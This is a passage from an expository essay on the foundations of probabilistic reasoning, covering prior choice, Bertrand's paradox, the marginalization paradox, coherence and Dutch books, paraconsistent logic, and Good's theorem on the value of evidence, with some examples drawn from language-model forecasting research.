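Someone who starts with equal probabilities for all lengths can convert them into probabilities for areas, and the event still has a probability of 1/2. The answer changes only if they ignore that starting point and spread the probability evenly over areas instead. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about data in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, which responds to a claim that Bayesian inference is inconsistent. Expressing the observations in another form doesn't change the conclusion if one converts the probabilities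 correctly. The difficulty is therefore in choosing the prior, the distribution a reasoner starts with.

Jaynes proposed finding the prior from the symmetries of the problem. If a change to the problem leaves the state of knowledge the same, the probabilities must stay the same too. For example, a person who has no idea of the scale of a length should use the same prior whether they measure it in inches or metres. This is possible only if the probability per unit of length is proportional to 1/length. A length between 1 and 2 inches is then as likely as one between 2 and 4 inches, because each range covers one doubling.

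With this prior, calculating from length and calculating from area give the same probability. Suppose the sides range from 1/16 of a foot to 1 foot, which is four doublings. Three of them lie below half a foot, so the probability that a side is shorter than half a foot is 3/4. The face areas range from 1/256 of a square foot to 1 square foot, which is eight doublings. Six of them lie below 1/4 of a square foot, so the probability is again 3/4.

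Jaynes's method makes the descriptions agree, but it doesn't answer van Fraassen's original question, in which the factory has no smallest cube. If we lower the minimum side to 1/1024 of a foot, the answer rises to 9/10, and it approaches 1 as the minimum approaches zero. With no minimum, there are infinitely many doublings and the prior adds up to infinity. The symmetry also doesn't strictly hold, because anyone who knows that the largest side is one foot knows something about the scale.

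### Maximum entropy

The maximum entropy method has a similar limit. The entropy of a list of probabilities is −Σ *p* log *p*, which is largest when they are all equal. Suppose a bakery sells boxes of one, two or three cakes, and we know only that the average box holds 2.5. Many distributions fit this average, and the one with the highest entropy gives the three sizes probabilities of about 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. Toda derives the method by requiring a reasoner who starts with equal probabilities to change them as little as its information allows.

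For a continuous quantity, we have to measure entropy relative to a starting distribution. Wallstrom (2007) explains in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* that without further information, the method simply returns that distribution. So maximum entropy gives 1/2 for the cube if we start with equal probabilities for all lengths, and 1/4 if we start with equal probabilities for all areas. The method is useful for adding information such as an average, but someone must first choose the distribution that represents ignorance.

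### Bertrand's chord and the jar

Jaynes's best-known test of the symmetry method was a problem Joseph Bertrand posed in 1888. Someone draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? Choosing the two endpoints at random gives 1/3. Choosing the chord's distance from the centre at random gives 1/2, and choosing its midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4.

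Jaynes chose 1/2, arguing that the answer must not change if the circle is slightly larger or in a slightly different place. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that these symmetries don't determine a single answer. They can be expressed mathematically in different ways, depending on how one imagines the chord being selected, and these recover every answer that indifference gives. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) takes indifference to require only that rotating the circle makes no difference, and proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is compatible with that.

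*Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends a unique solution, but only if the question is unambiguous and indifference is applied where the random selection takes place. This is closer to Drory's view than it sounds, since both make the answer depend on how the chord is selected. In the cube factory, knowing how the machine sets the size could justify one of the answers, but the original story doesn't include that information.

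People who accept Jaynes's rules can still derive different priors from them. Suppose a chemist finds a jar of an unknown compound, and the first sample dissolves in water. Jaynes's prior for an unknown chance of success makes it practically certain that the next sample will dissolve too, while a uniform prior gives 2/3. Van Horn, in *Unofficial Errata and Commentary for E. T. Jaynes's Probability Theory*, objects that the chemist isn't ignorant, because samples of one compound usually behave alike. He argues that Jaynes's own method, starting from a finite number of trials, leads to the uniform prior. But he has misgivings about this argument too, because one could instead treat all sequences of results as equally likely. That leads back to Carnap's problem, where past trials give no information about the next.

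### A point on a meridian

Some questions have two answers because they involve an event with probability zero. Suppose a point lands at random on a globe, and we learn that it lies exactly on the Greenwich meridian, the line from pole to pole through Greenwich. How likely is it to be within 30 degrees of the equator? If we treat equal stretches of the meridian as equally likely, the answer seems to be 1/3, because this part covers 60 of its 180 degrees. But we can also picture the meridian as a very thin strip of the surface, shaped like the peel on a segment of an orange. The strip is widest at the equator, and half its area lies within 30 degrees of it, which gives an answer of 1/2.

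*Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (Jaynes, 1994) explains that "on the meridian" is ambiguous. The probability of landing exactly on a line is zero, so we can't divide by it. We have to start with a region that has some area and shrink it to the line. The answer is 1/3 if that region is a strip of constant width and 1/2 if it is shaped like an orange slice. This explanation follows Jaynes's often-repeated rule of calculating with finite quantities first and taking the limit last.

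Yan and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by conditioning on a measured quantity instead of on an event alone. An instrument that reports the point's longitude defines a probability distribution for every possible reading, and together these distributions must reproduce the original distribution over the globe. This gives 1/2 for the meridian.

### The marginalization paradox

The hardest case for path independence is a set of problems that the statisticians Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek published in 1973. In these problems, two Bayesians, called B1 and B2, reason from the same model and data and reach different conclusions. An earlier paper by Stone and Dawid contains a simple example.

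Suppose a physicist wants to compare two radioactive samples. She times the wait for one click from each, but her stopwatch runs at an unknown speed. Let *x* and *y* be the two readings, and *θ* the average wait for the second sample divided by the average wait for the first. She thinks *θ* is either 1 or 4, with equal probability. Let *φ* be the second sample's click rate in the stopwatch's own units, which is unknown because the speed is. The probability density of the two readings is

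*θφ*² exp(−*φ*(*θx* + *y*))

B1 uses both readings. He treats all positive values of *φ* as equally likely and removes *φ* by adding up over all of them, a step called marginalization. Writing *z* for the ratio *y*/*x*, he finds that the probability of each *θ* is proportional to its prior probability times

*θ*/(*θ* + *z*)³

The separate readings have dropped out, and only their ratio matters.

B2 takes a shortcut. The unknown speed affects both readings equally, so the distribution of their ratio doesn't depend on it. He therefore uses only *z* and never needs a prior for *φ*. His result is the prior probability of *θ* times

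*θ*/(*θ* + *z*)²

If the two readings are equal, *z* is 1. B1 then gives *θ* = 1 a probability of 0.80, and B2 gives it 0.61. No other prior for *θ* would let B2 match B1 for every value of *z*.

Dawid, Stone and Zidek later stated the intuition behind the paradox as a "reduction principle". If a method uses *x* and *z* but its answer depends only on *z*, applying the method to *z* alone should give the same answer. This principle is close to desideratum IIIa. They attributed the paradox to B1's prior for *φ*, which spreads equal weight over an infinite range. Such a prior is called "improper" because it adds up to infinity instead of one.

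Jaynes thought both Bayesians reasoned correctly, but about different problems, because B1 has prior information about *φ* that B2 ignores. If B1 used a proper prior, one that adds up to one, the actual readings would generally matter as well as their ratio, so B2 could no longer drop them. Jaynes also stressed that improper priors don't always cause a conflict. In the stopwatch example, the two agree if B1's prior for *φ* is proportional to 1/*φ*, which is also improper. He regarded this as a new way to define complete ignorance, and as the most important result of the dispute.

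In Stone, Dawid and Zidek's reply, *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology*, the authors replace B1's prior with a proper one, proportional to exp(−*λφ*). It becomes flatter as *λ* shrinks. The factor for each *θ* is now

*θ*/(*λ* + *x*(*θ* + *z*))³

If we fix the readings and let *λ* go to zero, we get B1's result. But the physicist shouldn't expect the readings to stay fixed. A flatter prior makes very high click rates more likely, so she should also expect shorter waits, and *x*/*λ* stays about the same size on average.

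For equal readings, the probability that *θ* = 1 is 0.33 if *x* is a tenth of *λ*, 0.67 if *x* equals *λ*, and 0.78 if *x* is ten times *λ*. It approaches B1's 0.80 only for readings far larger than *λ*. By the law of total probability, the average of this probability over the readings she should expect, given that they are equal, is exactly B2's 0.61 for every *λ*, however small. B1's answer therefore isn't a good approximation to the answers from any of these proper priors.

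Stone and colleagues offered to bet against anyone who sided with B1. They would draw *θ* from the agreed prior and simulate the ratio *z*. Whenever *z* came out close to 1, B1 would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if *θ* = 1. But *θ* would be 1 in only 61% of those cases, so at that price he would lose about 19 cents per ticket on average.

This argument is stronger than Jaynes's, because B1 shouldn't lose such bets if he had useful information that B2 lacked. Van Horn admired Jaynes's book but concluded in his commentary that Jaynes "got this one wrong". When Van Horn reworked one of Jaynes's examples with a proper prior and took the limit last, as Jaynes recommended, he got B2's answer.

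Wallstrom argues in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors* that B1's mistake is the step from "the answer depends only on *z*" to "this is the answer given *z*". That step cancels a number from the top and bottom of a fraction, which is valid with a proper prior because the number is finite. With B1's prior the number is infinite, and cancelling it can give almost any answer. Wallstrom therefore rejects the claim that improper priors are inconsistent in themselves. He credits Jaynes with tracing the trouble to careless use of infinite quantities, but not with explaining the disagreement.

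Both sides agreed that an improper prior makes sense only as a limit of proper ones, but Wallstrom shows that they disagreed about the kind of limit. Jaynes held the data fixed while the prior became flatter. Stone required the approximation to be good on average over the data one should expect, and this requirement removes the paradox. It allows the usual ignorance priors when the only unknown is a location or a scale, which may be why these priors work so well in simple problems. But for many problems with several related variables, no suitable limit seems to exist. This is a serious difficulty for Jaynes's hope that every state of knowledge, including complete ignorance, determines a single prior.

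Van Horn doesn't think giving up improper priors is a disaster, because common sense and physical limits usually allow a proper one. For instance, the physicist can be sure that her stopwatch doesn't run a million times too fast. With a proper prior, B1's and B2's methods can't produce conflicting answers to the same question, but the physicist still has to choose how to spread the probability over the remaining speeds.

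## Freedom from contradiction

In everyday speech, we call people consistent if they don't contradict themselves. Jaynes's requirements are stricter, because a reasoner can avoid every contradiction and still ignore evidence, or change its answer when someone rewords the question.

A set of statements is logically consistent if they can all be true together. Suppose a host says "Tom or Ben will come to dinner", "Tom won't come" and "Ben won't come". Any two can be true together, but all three can't, so checking statements in pairs can miss a contradiction.

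Coherence is the corresponding property of probabilities. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if one probability distribution fits all of them. If the host gives "Tom will come" a probability of 0.7 and "Tom or Ben will come" only 0.6, no distribution fits, because the second statement is true whenever the first is, so it can't be less probable. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, likens this mistake to believing that Tom will come while disbelieving that Tom or Ben will.

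If someone is certain of every statement in a list, their probabilities are coherent exactly when the statements are logically consistent. If they are less than certain, their probabilities can be coherent even when the statements are inconsistent. For example, the host can coherently give each of the three dinner statements a probability of 0.6, although they can't all be true. Similarly, an author can trust every sentence of a book and still expect the book to contain a mistake. Philosophers call this puzzle the preface paradox.

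### Three small reasoners

Logical consistency and coherence do not depend on how a reasoner reached its answers or what evidence it had, unlike path independence and the total evidence requirement.

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone draws a coin and tosses it repeatedly. A machine given all this information always assigns heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, whatever the earlier results. Before the first toss, 1/2 is correct. After eight heads and two tails, the odds are 4,096 to 1 that the coin favours heads, and the correct probability is about 0.80. The machine's probabilities of 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails are still coherent, since they fit a fair coin, but the machine violates the total evidence requirement by ignoring the tosses. Presenting the tosses in another order wouldn't expose the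 fault, because the answer would again be 1/2.

Now suppose a weather service answers each customer in a separate conversation. It gives one customer a probability of 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for a dry day. Another customer asks in different words, and the service answers 0.4 and 0.6 from the same data. Each conversation is coherent, but the service violates path independence. Its answers are incoherent only when taken together, since no distribution gives rain a probability of both 0.7 and 0.4.

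A reasoner can also be path independent without being coherent, as the museum was when it took the smallest plausibility in the chain. If it assigns 0.5 to the loan, and 0.5 to the insurer's approval given that the loan is agreed, it assigns 0.5 to both together, but the product rule requires 0.25.

### Why one contradiction proves everything

In classical logic, a contradiction doesn't stay where it started. Suppose a clinic's database contains "Mrs Bell is allergic to penicillin" from one doctor and "Mrs Bell is not allergic to penicillin" from another. A program can then prove that the clinic is on fire:

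1. Mrs Bell is allergic. So "Mrs Bell is allergic or the clinic is on fire" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part.
2. Mrs Bell is not allergic. So the other part of that statement must be true, and the clinic is on fire.

The same two steps prove any other statement, and also its negation. Logicians call this explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician, but dates the general acceptance of explosion to the late nineteenth century. Explosion also follows from the usual definition of a valid argument, which is that its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false. Contradictory premises can't all be true, so any argument from them is valid, whatever its conclusion.

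Scientists don't infer every possible claim from a theory that contradicts itself. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, an electron circles the nucleus without radiating energy, but the theory also included Maxwell's equations, under which such an electron must radiate. Physicists used the theory without inferring every possible claim about electrons from it.

A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction in it doesn't imply everything, and logicians have found several ways to build one. Stanisław Jaśkowski treated a body of information as a discussion in which each speaker is consistent but disagrees with others. A program following his approach wouldn't combine the two doctors' claims about Mrs Bell. Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor instead drew conclusions from consistent parts of the information, each as large as it can be without a contradiction.

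A more radical method adds a third truth value, "both true and false". If Mrs Bell's allergy has this value, so does its negation. "Mrs Bell is allergic or the clinic is on fire" then counts as true, because its first part is true as well as false. But "the clinic is on fire" can still be simply false, so the second step of the proof fails. A major drawback is that in the best-known logic of this kind, one can no longer always infer B from A and "if A then B", unless one adds another form of "if". Diderik Batens's adaptive logics partly avoid this drawback by using the classical steps until a contradiction turns up and then withdrawing only the conclusions it affects.

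People can use paraconsistent logics without believing that any contradiction is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* explains that one can call a theory inconsistent without calling it absurd.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, connected a paraconsistent reasoner to a language model. The reasoner queries the model twice about each basic statement, once to see whether it can verify the statement and once to see whether it can refute it. They applied the method to 228 statements about the safety of medicines, from which the program inferred another 712. It found 92 contradictions, which corresponded to medical errors such as the conclusion that opioids are not addictive. The contradictions stayed local, so the program did not go on to prove every other statement about medicines.

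Keeping a contradiction from spreading does not resolve it. The clinic's database still supports two answers about Mrs Bell, and a doctor has to find out which is right before prescribing. But no general procedure can find every contradiction, so containment is useful even to a reasoner that repairs each one it finds.

### De Finetti's theorem

Incoherent probabilities have a consequence of their own, which appears when a reasoner treats them as prices. Suppose a ticket pays one euro if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A reasoner that gives the event a probability of 0.6 should then be willing to buy the ticket for 60 cents, or to sell it for 60 cents. A Dutch book is a set of bets at a reasoner's own stated probabilities that loses the reasoner money whatever happens. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, observed that someone who breaks the laws of probability is open to one,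 and Bruno de Finetti turned the idea into a theorem:

*A finite set of stated probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it.*

Suppose exactly one of two candidates, Ada or Bruno, will win an election. A reasoner assigns a probability of 0.6 to Ada winning and 0.5 to Bruno winning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses the same two numbers. A bookmaker sells the reasoner a ticket on Ada for €0.60 and a ticket on Bruno for €0.50, each of which pays €1 if that candidate wins. The reasoner pays €1.10 and gets back €1, so it loses 10 cents whoever wins. If the two probabilities added up to 0.9, the bookmaker could make the same profit by buying both tickets from the reasoner for €0.90.

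The bookmaker can make a similar book against the dinner host. The bookmaker sells the host a ticket on "Tom will come" for 70 cents and buys one on "Tom or Ben will come" for 60 cents. If Tom comes, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If only Ben comes, the bookmaker receives a euro from the second ticket. If neither comes, no ticket pays. The bookmaker therefore keeps at least 10 cents in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct bets of this sort for a violation of each rule of probability.

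The other half of the theorem is that coherent probabilities never allow a guaranteed loss. If probabilities are coherent, some distribution fits all of them. Under that distribution, each ticket pays out its price on average, so every combination of bets has an average gain of zero. A combination that lost money in every case would have a negative average gain, so none exists. According to the encyclopedia, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved this half in 1955.

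### The size of incoherence

A bookmaker who sells twice as many tickets makes twice the profit, so the profit alone doesn't measure how incoherent the probabilities are. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) therefore limits the total stake, which is the sum of the payouts printed on all the tickets bought or sold. In the election example, two tickets with a printed payout of €1 each make a total stake of €2, and the guaranteed profit is 10 cents, or 0.05 per unit staked.

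The same number measures how far the probabilities are from coherence. The probabilities for Ada and Bruno must add up to 1. The smallest correction lowers each probability by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45. If both changed by less than 0.05, the sum would stay above 1.

This holds for any finite set of events. Let *pᵢ* be the stated probability of event *i*, and let *bᵢ* be the bookmaker's stake on it, which is negative when the bookmaker sells the ticket. Let *Mᵢⱼ* be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked is

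max over *b* of [min over *j* of Σᵢ *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*)], where Σᵢ |*bᵢ*| ≤ 1

The distance to the nearest coherent set is

min over *π* of [max over *i* of |*π*(*i*) − *pᵢ*|]

where *π* is a probability distribution over the outcomes and *π*(*i*) is the probability it gives to event *i*. The distance is therefore the largest change that the smallest possible correction makes to any single number.

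We can see why the two are equal by imagining a game in which the bookmaker chooses the stakes and an opponent chooses the distribution *π*. The bookmaker receives the average profit under *π*.

- If the bookmaker chooses first, the opponent can put all the probability on the outcome that is worst for those stakes. The best the bookmaker can do is to secure the largest guaranteed profit.
- If the opponent chooses first, the bookmaker can put the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability under *π*. The opponent's best choice is then the distribution closest to the stated probabilities, and the bookmaker receives the distance.

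The minimax theorem implies that the order in which the players choose makes no difference in this kind of game, so the profit equals the distance. Dragonevskiy (2026) gives the same short proof in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* and credits the result to earlier work.

Spreading a correction over several inconsistent probabilities makes the change to each one smaller. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a language model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The last probability should equal the sum of the first two, but it is 0.0334 higher. Spreading the correction equally over all three changes each by about 0.011, which is also the profit a bookmaker can guarantee per unit staked.

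The measure also applies to a failure of path independence. A bookmaker can buy a ticket on rain from the weather service at 0.4 in one conversation and sell it back at 0.7 in another. The profit is 0.3 on a stake of 2, or 0.15 per unit staked. The single answer nearest to both prices is 0.55, which differs from each by 0.15. Dragonevskiy uses the economic term "law of one price" for the requirement that these prices agree.

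Adding a question can increase a reasoner's measured incoherence but can't reduce it, so a low figure from a few loosely related questions is weak evidence that the reasoner is coherent in general.

### Must a reasoner bet?

A person with incoherent probabilities won't necessarily lose money. They can refuse to bet, or they may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. If the bookmaker took the opposite side of every bet, the person would be certain to win. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls such a set of bets a "Czech book".

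Being willing to accept each bet on its own doesn't commit someone to accepting all of them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but not both, because then he might have to walk home. A Dutch book usually requires the reasoner to accept several bets together.

Many philosophers reply that the bets matter because they reveal a conflict in the probabilities, not because the reasoner would lose money. They cite Ramsey, who wrote that an incoherent person's choice would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". In the election, a ticket on Ada and a ticket on Bruno together pay exactly one euro whoever wins. The reasoner values that same euro at €1.10 when it comes as two tickets and at €1.00 when it comes as a coin. These valuations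 violate path independence whether or not anyone offers a bet.

This is a good answer to the objection about refusing to bet, but it doesn't cover every case. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof might give it a probability of 0.9. That is incoherent, because a mathematical truth can't turn out false, but the person hasn't valued one thing in two ways and may have judged their evidence sensibly.

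The step from belief to price needs defending too. Suppose the reasoner believes in Ada's victory to degree 0.6 and in her defeat to degree 0.5. Its expected gain from buying Ada's ticket for 60 cents is then 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.60 = −0.06, so the price is unfair by the reasoner's own estimate. As the philosopher Brian Hedden noted, treating a degree of belief as a fair price already assumes that the degrees of belief in a claim and its negation add up to 1, which is part of what the argument should prove.

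A reasoner can also set separate buying and selling prices, such as paying at most 30 cents for a ticket on rain and selling one for no less than 60. Dragonevskiy restates the statistician Peter Walley's theorem that such a reasoner avoids a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of probabilities fits between its buying and selling prices. So Shafer's person who knows nothing about life around Sirius can avoid a Dutch book without choosing a single number. De Finetti's argument, like Cox's, assumes that one number expresses each belief.

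Christensen tried to remove the dependence on betting behaviour. He argued that incoherent beliefs sanction a set of bets as fair, whether or not the person would accept them, even though the bets can't all be fair. According to the encyclopedia, beliefs sanction bets only in combination with preferences, so the fault may not lie in the beliefs alone, but the argument succeeds for a reasoner that uses its degrees of belief to evaluate options in the standard way.

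That conclusion covers any reasoner that acts on single stated probabilities, though it doesn't prove that all incoherence is irrational. Cox's theorem and arguments from accuracy support the same rules without mentioning bets. Incoherence can also be measured without real bets. Nobody can trade at the forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected, and they use the profit only to measure how badly the forecasts fit together.

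### Coherence is not truth

A bookmaker can construct a Dutch book without knowing anything about the events, because the profit depends only on how the prices relate to one another. Avoiding Dutch books therefore doesn't make a reasoner's probabilities accurate. Ramsey distinguished this "lesser logic" of consistency from a larger logic of discovery.

Dragonevskiy trained a small language model to answer factual questions and penalised it for any profit that a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against it. In two of the four runs, the model became more coherent but got worse at reaching true conclusions. He found that the model could fail either by giving every claim a probability of 0.5 or by giving confident answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts.

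Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is coherent on every question, because a probability distribution can put all its probability on one outcome. He will lose most of his bets, but only because stocks don't behave as he expects, not because his prices guarantee a loss.

Evidence won't necessarily correct such a dogmatist. Suppose a man is certain that his neighbour is a spy, and then sees the neighbour baking bread at the local bakery. This fits his belief, since a spy needs a cover. Because he gives zero probability to the neighbour being innocent, the probability of seeing him at the bakery equals the probability of seeing him there if he is a spy. The two cancel in Bayes' rule, and the probability that the neighbour is a spy stays at 1. If the man sees something that has zero probability under his belief, Bayes'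 rule gives no answer, because it would require dividing by zero. His beliefs can stay coherent but wrong even if he conditions correctly, in any order, on everything he considers possible.

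## Using all the relevant evidence

The man who thinks his neighbour is a spy takes the trip to the bakery into account, although it can't change his mind. Other people keep a belief by ignoring evidence, and neither coherence nor path independence rules this out.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed the rule against disregarding relevant evidence in *On the application of inductive logic* (1947), and philosophers now call it the requirement, or principle, of total evidence. Schurz (2025) states in *The requirement of total evidence* that if E is all the relevant evidence a person has, their probability for a hypothesis H should be P(H|E). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap considered the requirement part of methodology. His inductive logic determines how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, but not which body of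 evidence to use.

### What a reasoner may leave out

The requirement would be hopeless if it covered everything a person knows. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*, remarked that if we had to estimate the chance that an acquaintance will live another fifteen years, we might find it impossible to lay out all our evidence. The word "relevant" makes the task smaller. Evidence E is irrelevant to H, given what else the reasoner knows (K), when

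P(H|E, K) = P(H|K)

Leaving out E then makes no difference to the answer.

In this definition, whether a piece of evidence is relevant can depend on K. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and H is the claim that the coins match. Learning only that the first coin landed heads leaves the probability of H at 1/2, and so does learning only that the second landed heads. Learning both raises it to 1. A reasoner who checked each result separately and discarded any that left the probability unchanged would discard both and leave H at 1/2.

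Relevant evidence can also become irrelevant once the reasoner learns something else. If a nurse tells a doctor that a patient's blood test came back positive, the doctor has evidence of illness. But once the doctor has read the laboratory's result herself, the nurse's report adds nothing. The result "screens off" the report from the illness.

Schurz uses screening off to ask whether an employer who ignores an applicant's sex violates the requirement. A factory is hiring for a job that takes a lot of physical strength. Men are stronger on average, so sex is relevant while the factory knows little else about the applicants. If the factory tests each applicant's strength directly, the result screens off sex, and it can ignore sex without losing accuracy. This works only if the tests are accurate and cover nearly everything that directly affects how well someone does the job.

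Statisticians use the same idea to compress data. A summary is a sufficient statistic if, once we know it, the rest of the data is irrelevant to the hypotheses under consideration. Suppose we toss a coin from the earlier bag, where each coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and get eight heads and two tails. These results can come in 45 orders, which are all equally likely for either kind of coin, so we can keep the two counts and forget the order. But a summary is sufficient only for certain hypotheses. If someone might have swapped the coin between tosses, eight heads followed by two tails is better evidence of a swap than the same results in a mixed order, and a reasoner who kept only the counts would lose that evidence.

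### Why use all of it?

A. J. Ayer raised a problem for treating probability as a logical relation between a hypothesis and evidence. Torsell (2024) retells his example in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A bettor knows that the champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse, and knows many other things about the race. Eclipse has one probability of winning given the jockey alone and another given everything the bettor knows. Both probabilities correctly measure how far the evidence they are based on supports a win, so Ayer asks why the bettor should base his bet on the second.

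One answer is that coherence already requires it. If a person is certain of some fact F, then P(F) = 1, and by the law of total probability

P(H) = P(H|F) × 1 + P(H|not F) × 0 = P(H|F)

Schurz credits this argument to Carl Hempel and Patrick Suppes, and considers it insufficient. In his example, the chance of rain where a person lives is 20%, and learning that the barometer has fallen raises it to 95%. Someone who would rather expect sunshine can stay coherent by becoming less certain that the barometer fell. Real people also don't have a complete set of coherent probabilities. They estimate from the few facts they recall, so they need a reason to recall the unwelcome ones too.

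### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to use all the relevant evidence. He proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Torsell shows that Frank Ramsey had earlier left a similar proof in an unpublished note, and that Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, had published a closely related argument in 1931.

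Suppose a patient is ill with probability 0.3. Treatment is worth +10 if the patient is ill and −5 if the patient is healthy, and doing nothing is worth 0. Treating without further information has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so the doctor does nothing.

Now she can use a free test that detects 80% of ill patients but also gives a positive result for 20% of healthy ones. Out of all patients, 24% are ill and test positive, 14% are healthy and test positive, 6% are ill and test negative, and 56% are healthy and test negative. We can divide the expected value of each action between the two results:

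| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.24 × 10 − 0.14 × 5 = 1.7 | 0.06 × 10 − 0.56 × 5 = −2.2 | −0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the test, the doctor has to choose one row for everybody. With it, she can choose the better cell in each column by treating after a positive result and doing nothing after a negative one. This raises her expected value from 0 to 1.7.

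The general proof works the same way. Let *U*(*a*, *h*) be the utility of action *a* if hypothesis *h* is true. The cell for action *a* and result *e* is

*V*(*a*, *e*) = Σₕ *P*(*h*, *e*) *U*(*a*, *h*)

After seeing *e*, the reasoner picks the action with the highest expected utility given *e*. That expected utility is *V*(*a*, *e*) divided by *P*(*e*), so the same action also has the highest *V*(*a*, *e*). The theorem then states that

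Σₑ maxₐ *V*(*a*, *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ *V*(*a*, *e*)

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing immediately. Let *a*\* be the best single action. In every column, the best cell is at least as good as the cell for *a*\*, so the best cells together are at least as good as the whole *a*\* row. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares looking first to letting a government choose the best tax regime for each state instead of one for the entire country.

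The two sides are equal if *a*\* is a best choice whatever the result. For example, a positive result on a test with 50% sensitivity and a 45% false-positive rate would raise the probability of illness from 0.30 to only about 0.32. Treatment is worthwhile only above 1/3, so this test is relevant to the illness but has no value for the doctor's decision.

The theorem is about averages. The 14% of patients who are healthy but test positive are harmed by treatment and would have been better off without the test. Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that true evidence can mislead. Looking at the evidence is still better in expectation because, by the reasoner's own estimate, the helpful results outweigh the misleading ones.

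The theorem also applies beyond practical decisions. Schurz treats a prediction as an action and its score as the utility, so the same proof shows that a forecaster should expect to predict at least as well with more evidence. Pettigrew describes a version by Graham Oddie in which learning never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's probabilities. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the theorem to uncertain evidence of the kind Jeffrey studied, such as the customs officer's look at a smudged label.

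Good's proof is about collecting new evidence, while Carnap's requirement is about using the evidence one already has. Good replied that consulting one's own records is also an observation, and usually takes little effort. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, think that he confused two rules. In their view, decision theory implies that one should seek free evidence, but basing one's beliefs on all the evidence is part of setting up the probabilities. They are right about an ideal Bayesian, whose probabilities already reflect everything it has learned. Good's reply is better suited to a person or a computer that has to look up stored evidence.

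### Costs and predictions

A test may not be worth having if getting the result has a downside. The doctor's test is worth 1.7, so if waiting for the result harms the patient by 2, the doctor does better without it. Pettigrew adds the opportunity cost, which is whatever else one could have done with the time.

Gathering evidence can have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and could first read a plot summary that reveals the villain. The summary is free, but reading it would spoil the novel.

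Schwarz also describes a case in which a psychologist puts a dollar into whichever of two boxes she thinks you would pick if you had no information about them. Someone who saw her do it offers you a note naming the colour of the right box, and you think the note is 90% likely to be correct. If you don't read it, you can expect to get the dollar. If you do, you will follow it and can expect 90 cents on average. Good's proof fails here because your uninformed choice is linked to where the money is.

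### Aversion to risk

Good assumed that people maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory that lets them give more weight to bad outcomes. To value a gamble, a person starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight is the probability itself, the result is ordinary expected utility, but a cautious person might use the square of the probability.

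Suppose the doctor is cautious in this way. Doing nothing is still worth 0. If she takes the test and follows it, the worst outcome is −5, she gets at least 0 with probability 0.86, and she gets 10 with probability 0.24. The plan is therefore worth

−5 + 0.86² × 5 + 0.24² × 10 ≈ −0.73

She refuses the free test. She can't solve this by planning to take it and do nothing, because she knows she would change her mind after a positive result. The probability of illness would then be 0.632, and treatment would be worth −5 + 0.632² × 15, or about 1.

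In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak concludes that looking for more evidence is sometimes irrational as a means to one's ends, because the gains don't make up for the risk of being misled. That leaves open whether not looking is still a fault from the point of view of belief. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that if this sort of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even from that point of view. One can instead take the doctor's refusal as a reason to doubt that such caution is rational. The two sides disagree about how to value risk, and Good's theorem can't settle the disagreement because it assumes an answer.

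### Probabilities that widen

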